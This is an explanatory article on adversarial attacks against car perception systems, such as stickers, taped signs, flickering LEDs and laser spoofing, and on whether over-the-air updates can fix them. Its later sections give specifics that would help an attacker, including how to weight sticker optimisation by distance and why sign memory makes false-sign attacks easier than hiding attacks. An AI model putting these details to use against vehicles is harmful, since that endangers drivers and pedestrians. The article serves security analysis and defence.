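# Fixing Adversarial Weaknesses in Car Perception by Over-the-Air Update

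## How cars perceive the road, how perception is attacked and what an update can change

A car's perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns raw signals into a list of objects, signs and lanes. Automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and driverless taxis all depend on it. The sensors are mostly cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and LiDAR (which measures distance with pulses of infrared laser light). Security researchers have fooled these systems with stickers, projected light and false laser echoes. Many car makers can now change a car's software, firmware or model weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) wirelessly, with an over-the-air update. Whether an update can remove a weakness in perception or only stop the one reported attack depends largely on where in the car the weakness is.

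### One stop sign, from lens to brake

When a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, light from the sign passes through the camera's lens and an optical filter and lands on an image sensor. The filter blocks infrared light, which would distort the colours. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, gives the filter's cut-off as roughly 700 nanometres, near the limit of human sight. Many image sensors have a rolling shutter, which records a picture one row of pixels after another, so the top and bottom of the picture come from slightly different moments.

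A signal-processing chip then reconstructs full colour from the raw brightness values, corrects the exposure, suppresses noise and shrinks the picture to the size the detection model accepts. The detection model, a neural network, outputs a list of detections, each with a box marking its position in the picture, a class and a confidence score. The stop sign might come out as a box 40 pixels wide with the class "stop sign" and a score of 0.93 out of 1. The software drops every detection whose score falls below a set threshold, so an attacker can hide the sign by lowering its score from 0.93 to 0.2.

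A single picture rarely determines whether a car recognises an object, because a tracker links detections over time. The tracker typically waits for several matching detections before it accepts an object, then keeps that object through a few missed detections. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 pictures a second records one every 46 centimetres. If a stop sign is legible from 50 metres, the camera takes about 108 pictures in which the car could read it. A sticker that defeats the detector in 90 percent of them still leaves about eleven in which the detector works, and whether the car stops depends on how close together those eleven are. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted pictures, signs passed or whole drives.

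Cars with several kinds of sensor then combine them, which engineers call fusion. In early fusion, the software projects the LiDAR's points onto the camera picture and a network processes both together. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects and the software pairs them up. A common rule accepts a pair when the two boxes overlap enough:

overlap = (area the boxes share) / (area they cover together) > τ

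where τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. For a stop sign the redundancy is thinner than it looks. LiDAR and radar may register a plate on a pole, but reading the word on it is in practice the camera's job. A stored map that lists known signs can serve as another check, in cars that have one.

Planning software takes the finished list and decides to stop at the line, and control software applies the brakes. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the one before it being correct. If the sign is missing from the list, the car will drive through the junction even if every later module works correctly.

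Whether a person is there to notice a mistake depends on how automated the car is, which the industry rates from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Driver assistance, which reaches up to level 2, can steer, brake or keep the car's distance, but a person must supervise. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when asked. At levels 4 and 5 the car is driverless, although a level 4 car can drive only in certain places or conditions. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) makes a similar distinction in its vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", while the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems was approved only in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft of that regulation, an active system performs all the moment-to-moment driving,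 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A sticker that hides a stop sign from the detector usually leaves it legible to people, so an attentive driver can still brake. If a false obstacle triggers hard braking on a motorway, the driver has almost no time to step in. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct either error, though such cars tend to carry more sensors. A maker can switch off an assistance feature and still leave the owner with a usable car, but switching off a robotaxi's driving system takes it off the road.

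### Ways to fool the system

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. If a model f gives the correct label y for a picture x, the attacker looks for a change δ, within some size limit, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. Laboratory work often keeps δ too faint for people to notice. On a road, the attacker normally cannot edit the pixels inside the car, so the change has to exist in the street and work from many distances and angles and in different light.

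Attackers usually use an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern designed to make a perception model err. The attacker makes a strong change in a small area instead of a faint change everywhere, and optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how ShapeShifter, an attack from 2018, used this averaging to produce stop signs that Faster R-CNN, a detector of that period, consistently reported as other objects under physical conditions. The detector is now outdated, but the approach has carried over to later designs. Gupta and Passerone also describe AdvRoad, a newer attack on models that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images alone. It uses posters that blend into the road surface and make the models report objects where the posters lie. Its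 designers confirmed the effect with physical tests.

AdvRoad is an appearing attack, which makes the car detect something that is not there. Showing a fake pedestrian on an electronic display to trigger an emergency stop is another. A hiding attack makes the car miss something that is there, such as the stop sign whose score drops below the threshold. Other attacks make the car misclassify an object it has detected. In one experiment described in Gupta and Passerone's survey, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

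A sensor-level attack corrupts the signal before any model processes it. Laser light can add false points to a LiDAR's measurements or suppress real ones, and radio signals can do something similar to radar. GhostStripe attacks cameras with light from LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. A rolling shutter catches the flicker at a different phase in each row, so the picture shows coloured stripes across a road sign. Other attacks use infrared laser light of 830 to 980 nanometres, which drivers cannot see. The camera's filter blocks most of this light, so the attacker compensates with much higher power.

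The evidence that these attacks work against cars on the road is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies. In 41 of them, researchers manipulated the input to the sensors, but only 15 studies included real-world tests. The rest relied on recorded data or simulators. Khan and colleagues' own experiment on fusion has the same limit. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded camera images, added matching clusters of points to the LiDAR data at the same spot, and concluded that an attacker who coordinates attacks on two sensors can defeat early fusion. They imitated the corrupted signals and did not build a device to produce them. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that fusion is safe by design, but it doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the attack at a roadside.

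Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with full access to its structure and weights can calculate which change to a pattern lowers the score fastest. One who can only query the model sees its outputs, perhaps just the final label, and has to improve the pattern by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on their own model, without access to the target, and relies on similar networks failing in similar ways. Khan and colleagues found that attacks without inside knowledge are largely confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar studies mostly assume full access. Carmakers should be cautious about relying on this, because anyone who buys the car also has a copy of its software, however well protected.

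### How an update reaches the car

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), each controlling particular functions such as braking. In *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates* (2022), Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh divide an update system into the maker's servers, a wireless link and a receiving computer in the car. They tested Uptane, a secure update framework that US researchers developed with the car industry. Makers' own systems vary, but the Uptane standard is public and shows the steps of an update well.

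The car first sends a manifest, a signed list of its installed software, to a server called the Director. The Director compares the list with the maker's records and selects the files for that car. A separate server, the Image repository, holds the files. Both servers supply signed metadata. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved the data, and a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether the file has changed. The Director keeps its signing keys online because it has to answer each car, while makers keep the keys for the Image repository offline. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore still lacks the other's signatures.

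Inside the car, a primary ECU downloads the files, checks all the metadata and passes the files on to secondary ECUs, which repeat the check in full or in part before installing anything. Under the Uptane standard, an ECU that cannot perform any check must not receive over-the-air updates. This can rule out ECUs with little memory or processing power, and a perception sensor may contain one.

The maker can send a complete file or a delta, which contains only the parts that differ from the previous version. Changing a threshold takes only a few bytes. Retraining usually shifts most of a model's weights, so the delta may be nearly as large as the whole model. Large updates are harder to deliver to cars that have limited data plans or stay offline for long periods.

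In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) requires the maker to ensure that the car has enough power to finish installing an update, and that it can restore the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails. Restoring the previous version in this way is a safeguard called a rollback. In a rollback attack, someone makes an ECU install an older, validly signed version, which brings back a weakness that the maker had fixed.

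A valid signature shows that the file came from the maker and arrived intact, but not that the new detection model is any better. The model may still fail against a slightly different sticker, or it may now miss cyclists at dusk, which would be a regression, an error that an update introduces in something that worked before. The update can also help attackers. Uptane's list of threats includes people who compare the old firmware with the new to find out what the maker fixed. A fix therefore has to survive an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

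### What an update can and cannot change

An update can reach most of the chain between the image sensor and the brakes:

- the weights of the detection model, after retraining
- thresholds, such as the lowest score that the software accepts or the overlap τ that fusion requires
- logic, for example how many detections the tracker waits for, whether a filter inspects the picture first, and what the car does when camera and map disagree
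- the firmware of some sensors, such as exposure settings, where the sensor's own computer can accept updates
- which features the car offers, and at what speeds or in what conditions

The UN's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a carmaker that only lowers a threshold is still issuing an update in the legal sense.

An update cannot replace a lens or an optical filter, or add a radar to a car built without one. If a filter lets through enough infrared light to form a false image, software can try to recognise that image, but the light still reaches the sensor. Software may lengthen the exposure of a rolling shutter to blur the stripes that flickering light produces, but this makes the image somewhat less sharp, and the sensor still records row by row. Some updates make it necessary to recalibrate a sensor, and Regulation No. 156 allows these only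 if a person with the right skills is present or in control of the process.

Computing power is the limit that owners are most likely to notice. Tesla sold between 3 and 4 million cars with its Hardware 3 computer from 2019 to 2023. That computer has half the memory of its successor and about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, according to Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers to Overheat*. It cannot run the full version 14 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software, so in the summer of 2026 the company released a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. Some owners then reported computer temperatures of up to 102 °C, above the 90 °C at which the software shuts the feature off. Stumpf calls these reports anecdotes, and nobody has established that the update is the cause. The difference in hardware is not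 in dispute, however, and it limits security fixes as much as new features, because a larger model or an additional filter has to fit into whatever computing time the old computer has left.

### Closed, narrowed and open

After an update, a weakness is *closed* if attackers fail even when they know the fix, within a stated threat model, which is a written account of what the attacker can do and know. It is *narrowed* if the known attacks fail but new ones of the same kind work. It is *open* if the original attack still works.

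Suppose a sticker covering a tenth of a stop sign hides it from a car in daylight, and the maker retrains the model on pictures of that sticker. If the same sticker still hides the sign from the updated car, the weakness is open. If that sticker no longer works, but a researcher with a copy of the new model can compute another of the same size that does, the weakness is narrowed. To call the weakness closed, the maker needs evidence that such a researcher cannot find a working sticker covering up to a tenth of the sign, at stated distances and in stated light. The claim would not apply to a sticker twice that size or to a laser.

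A verdict on whether an update fixed a weakness applies only to the software version and kind of hardware tested. The same release may fix a weakness on a new computer but only reduce it on an older one that runs a smaller model. A car that has been offline since before the release is as exposed as it was when the weakness was first reported.

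## The argument for fixing perception by update and the argument against it

Security researchers have reported to Tesla a weakness in the internal network of its cars and another in the way a camera read a road sign. Tesla repaired the network by over-the-air update within ten days, but the sign-reading problem stayed in the cars that had it. The difference may reflect the company's priorities, or it may mean that neural networks are harder to repair than ordinary software. Most of the argument about fixing perception by update is about how far the second explanation is true.

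### Two reports to Tesla

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, remotely took control of several functions of a Tesla Model S, both while it was parked and while it was being driven. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes a chain of flaws that led from the car's wireless connection, through several on-board computers, to the CAN bus, the internal network on which ECUs exchange messages. The team could also install modified firmware, because the car checked its files only with a checksum. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who changes a file can calculate a new one.

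Tesla's update repaired the individual flaws and added code signing. According to Nie and colleagues, a central computer called the gateway now verifies the signature on the updating program, and that program verifies the firmware for each ECU before installing it. Any modified file fails the check, so Tesla's engineers did not have to foresee every file an attacker might write. Remote attacks were still possible after the update. In 2018, Keen demonstrated one against the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and according to the lab, Tesla fixed that one immediately as well.

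*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work on driver assistance systems (ADAS) by the computer security company McAfee. The researchers did not need to break into the cars' systems. They designed stickers to fool their own image classifier, then tried them on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars used a camera system built around the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. The stickers fooled the cars too, and the researchers removed them until only a short strip of black tape remained on the 3 of a 35 mph sign. The camera still read the sign as 85 mph. When the driver engaged cruise control, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

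The acceleration seemed to happen only with the first version of the cruise control feature, and only when the driver engaged it in a particular way. According to Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, the car was moving slowly when it passed the sign, and the demonstration stopped at 50 mph. He also points out that the feature keeps its distance from the car in front whatever speed the sign shows, so the tape could not have made the Tesla ram stopped traffic.

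McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither said it planned to address the issue on the existing platform. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review, and those cars could not take the newer hardware. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to the trick. Up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes may have contained the same chip, but he found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on the others.

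Mobileye said that more recent versions of its camera handled such signs. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest version, and the tape did not appear to fool it, though the researchers called their testing very limited. A short test using an old attack cannot show whether the weakness was removed or only reduced. The chip had also changed, not just the software, so the result is poor evidence of what an update alone could have done for the 2016 cars, which remained vulnerable.

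Mobileye disputed that the tape was an attack. It argued that the altered sign would fool even a human into reading 85, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not for autonomous driving. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. This doesn't settle the matter, because a person who notices nothing odd might read either number. Mobileye had responded differently to an earlier experiment in which researchers projected false signs from a drone. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the company counted an input as "spoofing" only if a human would not be expected to recognise it as an attack. Together, these positions would limit attacks to signs that people read correctly without noticing the alteration.

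The difficulty extends beyond Mobileye. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and gives the example of a person whose sunglasses happen to defeat facial recognition. A company that does not regard a reported problem as a security flaw has less reason to treat it as urgent.

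Tesla had made a similar distinction some months before it heard about the tape, in its replies to a single report. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) showed that researchers could steer a compromised Model S with a wireless gamepad, and that stickers on the road could lead Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Tesla answered that it had already fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad demonstration with security updates in 2017 and 2018. It called the stickers "not a real-world concern", because the driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to.

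### The case for updates

Carmakers already repair ordinary perception mistakes by update. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on neural networks, describes the process. Engineers build a dataset, train the network, release it and test it. When they notice the network misbehaving, they add those errors to the training set and repeat the process, which he calls a "data engine loop."

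Stop signs are an example of what the fleet contributes. They can be odd sizes or in odd places, and trees or bad weather can hide part of them. Tesla therefore instructed cars on the road to look for anything that might be a stop sign and send the data back, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020). This gave the company roughly 10,000 images, showing far more awkward signs than a team of test drivers would be likely to see.

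By 2021 the process had become more elaborate. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes how Tesla ran new models in "ghost mode", where a model makes predictions but does not control the car. Engineers adjusted the triggers that determine which scenes a car saves, and turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. The new examples got their labels from human annotators, radar, and neural networks too slow to run in a car. The data for one release went through this loop seven times and ended up as a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

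The last step is to send the new model to every compatible car. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that many machine-learning products adapt to each user, so a single patch may not suit every copy and checking which copies are safe is harder. Cars largely avoid this problem when all those with the same computer run the same model file. The maker can test one file, send it to all of them and check each car's manifest to see whether it has arrived.

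To defend against an attack like the tape, the maker would collect pictures of signs with tape, graffiti and scratches, label them with the correct limit, retrain the model and keep the taped signs as a permanent test. Owners would not have to visit a workshop or know about the problem. This might have worked on the 2016 cars against the exact strip of tape that McAfee used, and nothing in the public record rules it out.

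Other strips of tape are harder to deal with, because the fleet can report only errors that have occurred. Suppose a model misreads one in every 1,000 damaged signs, and retraining reduces that to one in 10,000. Drivers who meet damaged signs by chance then face a tenth as many misreadings. But an attacker with a copy of the new model can try 100,000 alterations on a computer and keep the ten or so that work. Retraining on natural errors lowers the average error rate, but an attacker needs only one remaining error. Makers can respond by generating attacks themselves and training the model on them. Most of the critics' evidence concerns this method, called adversarial training.

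### The case against

A forgotten signature check is a mistake that a programmer can find and correct, but a model that misreads a taped sign may contain no such mistake. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that these weaknesses "cannot be 'fixed' or 'patched'" in the usual sense, because they come from the algorithms and their reliance on data. The model has learned patterns of colour and shape from its examples. If an attacker adds something the examples did not cover, the output can be arbitrary even though the code runs as intended. In the usual debate about software flaws, Comiter writes, few people know of the flaw but a remedy is easy to make, whereas with attacks on AI "the vulnerability is known but the remedy is unknown."

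Costs also favour the attacker. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares defending machine learning to a game of Whack-a-Mole and argues that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. As a demonstration, Lohn altered a photograph of a university building so slightly that people would struggle to see the difference, and a common image classifier became 99.9 percent sure that it showed a triceratops. The program had no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. However, Lohn had an exact copy of the model, the model had no special defence, and he changed the image file directly rather than placing something in front of a camera. Attacking a car would be harder, but retraining its model would also cost the maker more.

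Lohn and Hoffman add that the available fixes are partial and reduce performance. Their main example, the winning defence in a 2018 competition, is now dated. It cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79 to 62 percent, required additional training on over a billion images, and still left the system vulnerable to the same kind of alteration more than half the time.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) developed that defence in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained image classifiers on attacked pictures and added layers that suppress the noise an attack creates inside the network. Because the attacked pictures had to be prepared, training took about 30 times as much computation. In their tests, the attacker knew the whole model and could change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 256. When the attacker refined each picture ten times, the network classified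 55.7 percent correctly, compared with 27.9 percent for the best earlier method. With 2,000 refinements, its accuracy fell to 42.6 percent.

"More than half the time" overstates the effect of the attack, because a model that scores 62 percent on ordinary pictures already gets 38 percent wrong without one. The strongest attack lowered the score by about 19 points, a little under a third of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. The defence was a real improvement by the standard of the time, and it reduced the weakness. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 17 points, which in a car would mean more missed pedestrians and misread signs in everyday driving.

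Protection against one attack can also make another easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier for them to make tanks appear where there are none. Similarly, a detector trained to accept a stop sign from very little evidence might miss fewer stickered signs but also brake for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. Lohn and Hoffman call the evidence for such trade-offs early, but they conclude that leaving a patch uninstalled may sometimes be the best security decision. Lohn describes a related problem, in which a defence that assumes attackers will keep the average change per pixel small may fail against attackers who limit the largest change instead.

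Musser and colleagues, summarising a 2022 workshop, expected developers who cannot fully patch a model to be more likely to leave it in service with a known weakness. The 2016 Teslas fit that description, although Tesla never said publicly whether it could not fix the sign reading or did not think a fix worth the effort.

The critics' evidence comes mainly from image classifiers and attacks on individual pixels, and none of their works tested an update on a car. The works make a strong case that no general defense existed when they appeared, but a weaker case that a carmaker could not defend one kind of road sign against stickers of limited size.

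### Attacks may be rare, and other defences cheaper

Lohn and Hoffman also doubt that the attacks are much use outside the laboratory. They describe a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system, which could fail if a single frame from one badly shaded angle revealed the launcher. A stop-sign sticker faces a similar problem with a car's tracker, which needs only a few good detections close together to register the sign. But this protection is uneven. With the taped speed limit sign, the car displayed the wrong limit and then used it when the driver engaged cruise control.

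If attacks are rare, a more robust model may do more harm than good. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a conference paper from 2025, set out the comparison as a formula. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The authors assume that every attack succeeds against the normal model and that the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. The two models are then equally costly when

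cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the normal model, and the right side is the expected cost with the robust one. If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = A × p. For example, if the normal model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. The calculation leaves out the cost of training, which would make the robust model even less attractive.

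By the same formula, the 2018 defence would have justified its 17-point loss of accuracy only if attackers had altered more than a fifth of all pictures. Attacks on road signs are surely far rarer. If one sign reading in a million were an attack, and an attacked reading did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, a defence for a 95 percent accurate model would be justified only if it lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points. Raff and colleagues accept that general robustness methods have improved every year and are now reasonably effective for images, but robust models are still usually less accurate.

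They recommend looking first for controls outside the model. A hand-written rule can limit when the system acts on a prediction, and people can audit a random sample of its outputs. Lohn makes the same argument using the example of a stop sign with a sticker that makes the car read it as a 45 mph sign. The car may still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or if it has an instruction never to cross a blind junction at speed. Mobileye, too, said that autonomous vehicles would rely on crowd-sourced maps as well as cameras.

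One of these controls, regular retraining, is itself a reason to issue updates. Raff and colleagues suggest it as a way to make attacks become outdated. A sticker that an attacker spends months perfecting for one version may work poorly on the next. In experiments they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded 33 percent of the time or less, compared with 100 percent for attackers with full knowledge. Even an update that only narrows the weakness can therefore make attacks harder, provided that new versions arrive faster than attackers can adapt.

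But carmakers cannot adopt the paper's general advice as it stands, because Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that a company has to hand over to its users. A determined attacker can take the product apart and learn how the model works. Their example is antivirus software, but a car's detection model is also in users' hands. Sharing one model across a fleet also makes p hard to estimate. A pattern that works on one car may work on all the others with the same software, so a single published design could turn a rare attack into a common one. Comiter calls this dependence on a shared model a monoculture.

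The estimate also depends on whether the car has a human driver. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, said attackers were unlikely to try such tricks "until we have truly autonomous vehicles" and hoped developers would have dealt with the flaws by then. Driverless taxis have since entered service. Tesla dismissed the lane stickers because a driver could take over, and Mobileye defended its camera on the grounds that it only assisted a driver, but neither argument applies to a driverless car.

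## Reproducing a reported attack and finding which part of the car it exploits

A report of an attack on a car usually describes a symptom, such as a stop sign that the car ignored or a sudden stop for no reason. Before choosing a fix, the maker's engineers have to reproduce the symptom on the same hardware and software version, then find where the error starts between the lens and the brakes. Reproducing the attack can be hard because researchers develop most attacks on their own models, and many of those attacks have no effect on a production car.

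### Why an attack that works in the laboratory can fail on a car

An attacker who optimises a pattern on one model tends to exploit quirks of that model, so the pattern may work poorly on a carmaker's own model, which the attacker never saw. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect with SIB, an older pattern that makes a detector see a stop sign where there is none. Its designers had optimised it on the detector YOLO v3, and it fooled that detector in 98.6 percent of 1,000 simulated pictures. On seven other detectors it succeeded in 0.5 to 20.4 percent of pictures, and on five of those in fewer than 5 percent.

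Even a pattern that fools the car's detector may not change what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with three published hiding attacks on them. They filmed the signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards stop signs at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), discarding detections at those rates. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2 percent of pictures on average, but the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

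The researchers traced this to the tracker. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one test the detector still found the stickered sign in 90.4 percent of pictures taken between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to start braking.

The 71.2 percent is also higher than the sticker's actual effect, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector, an old one called YOLO v2, never found the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The sticker hid the sign only at closer range, in 10 percent of pictures from 5 to 10 metres and 42 percent from 4 to 5 metres. Anyone reproducing an attack therefore needs to repeat the drive past an unaltered sign and count only the misses that the sticker added. Some cars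 cannot read certain signs at all. One of the two that Ma and colleagues tested had no stop sign recognition, so it would have missed a stop sign with or without a sticker.

Failing to reproduce an attack can mislead in the other direction. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the stickers for the part of the approach that matters, from the furthest point at which the detector can see the sign to the last point at which the car can still stop. They also corrected how often the optimisation practised on each size of sign. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the picture with a width of

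s = f × L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of pictures the camera takes while the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². The camera takes four times as many pictures per pixel of growth when the sign is 30 pixels wide as when it is 60 pixels wide, whereas earlier designers had given every size the same weight. With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of runs on average, up from none.

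If a carmaker tries the reported sticker on its car and nothing happens, it has learned only that this sticker fails. An attacker who knows the car's braking distance may still be able to exploit the weakness.

### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of such attacks on production cars and presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025 as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four models from leading US brands and estimate that the test covers at least 33.2 percent of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. To protect the makers, they published a list of five models, one of them a decoy, and did not reveal which car gave which result.

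The team chose three hiding attacks, published in 2017, 2019 and 2022. These were the only hiding attacks shown, with printed signs, to fool a model their designers could not inspect, so they were probably the published ones most likely to work on a car. The team used two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to generate the patterns for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

This gave them 30 combinations to test. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on sunny afternoons. If the car showed the correct sign on its display, the attack had failed.

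Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall attack success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. These rates are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly reported the share of pictures in which a research model missed the sign, while the cars' figure is the share of signs passed.

Three runs are few for any one combination, since a sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. But if many of the stickers had worked half the time, the team would also have seen plenty of mixed results, and they saw none. A carmaker checking a single report doesn't have results from many stickers to compare. To be 95 percent confident that a sticker works in fewer than 5 percent of passes, its engineers would need to see 59 failures in a row.

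The two combinations that always worked matter more to the makers of the vulnerable cars than the average does. On those cars, a sticker designed without any access to the system was more reliable than the same kind of attack usually is against research models. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced the study as a demonstration that cheap stickers can make signs undetectable to some vehicles. That is accurate, but readers of the announcement alone would not guess that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. The designers of the 2022 attack had reported success against a commercial car, but the NDSS team concluded that this success did not generalise to other models.

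The set-up probably made hiding the sign look harder than it would be on a public road. At 5 mph a camera takes five times as many pictures of the approach as at 25 mph, so the car gets more chances to find the sign. The test also counted an attack as failed if the car recognised the sign late, but a car doing 35 mph that first recognises a stop sign from 5 metres away will show it on the display and still drive over the line.

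The team reported its findings to the companies involved. The paper first appeared in September 2024, so updates since then may have changed the results in either direction.

### Sign memory

While trying to explain the low success rate, the team found an unexpected feature. The researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid the sign, waited 60 seconds and then drove past where it had been. In three of the four cars, the system kept the detected sign for the full minute and dropped it only after the car had passed the spot. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization, and a shorter name for it is "sign memory".

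Sign memory is useful in ordinary driving because a lorry may block a sign that still applies. It lasts much longer than a typical tracker's memory. Baidu's driving system Apollo, for example, deletes an object after it has been missing for six frames in a row, or a fifth of a second at 30 frames a second.

With sign memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. If it fails once, the car remembers the sign and the sticker has no further effect. An appearing attack has to work only once, after which the car remembers a sign that does not exist.

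The effect on the odds is large. Suppose the car gets n separate chances to register a sign as it approaches, and the attack has its effect at each chance with probability p. As a simplification, treat the chances as independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. Then, per sign passed:

hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, the formulas give these results:

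| Success at each chance | Hiding, per sign passed | Appearing, per sign passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | practically 0 | 65 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent | practically 100 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | practically 100 percent |

An attack that works at half of the car's chances to detect a sign would almost never hide a real sign but would almost always create a false one. A sticker has to work at 99 percent of those chances to hide nine signs out of ten, while a poster that works at only one chance in ten still produces a false sign on about two passes out of three.

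On a real road, the chances are correlated. A sticker that fails at 20 metres on one picture will probably fail on the next, since the distance and light have hardly changed. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, an attack with a 50 percent success rate would hide or create a sign on half of all passes. Results for real cars lie somewhere between that and the table's figures for independent chances. Across that range, sign memory never makes it easier to hide a sign than to make one appear, given the same success rates.

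An example in the NDSS paper shows why an average over pictures can mislead even without any randomness. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, so it succeeds in 50 percent of pictures. A hiding attack with this pattern fails on every pass, because the car has already memorised the sign in the far half, while an appearing attack succeeds on every pass.

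Speed matters as well. If a sign is legible from a distance d, and a car travelling at speed v needs to see it for a time t before memorising it, the number of chances is roughly

n = d / (v × t)

If a sign is legible from 50 metres and a car needs half a second to detect it, the car gets ten chances at 36 km/h. A sticker that defeats 90 percent of those chances hides the sign on 35 percent of passes. At 72 km/h the car gets five chances, and the sticker succeeds on 59 percent of passes. At the test speed of 8 km/h it gets about 45, and the sticker succeeds on about 1 percent. The half second is only an example, since makers do not publish the real value, but the sticker would succeed more often at higher speeds whatever the value. A maker that tests a hiding attack only at walking pace could therefore wrongly conclude that its car is safe.

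When the researchers applied a measure of this kind to earlier attacks designed with full access to the model, average success fell from about 56 percent to about 7 percent. Hiding attacks succeeded about 13 percent of the time when transferred to a model the attacker could not inspect. That is much closer to the 6.67 percent on real cars than to the 51.6 percent in the original papers, so a good part of the gap probably comes from how researchers counted successes, and less of it from carmakers having sturdier models. Some refinements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to an attack's success rate added only about one point by the new measure.

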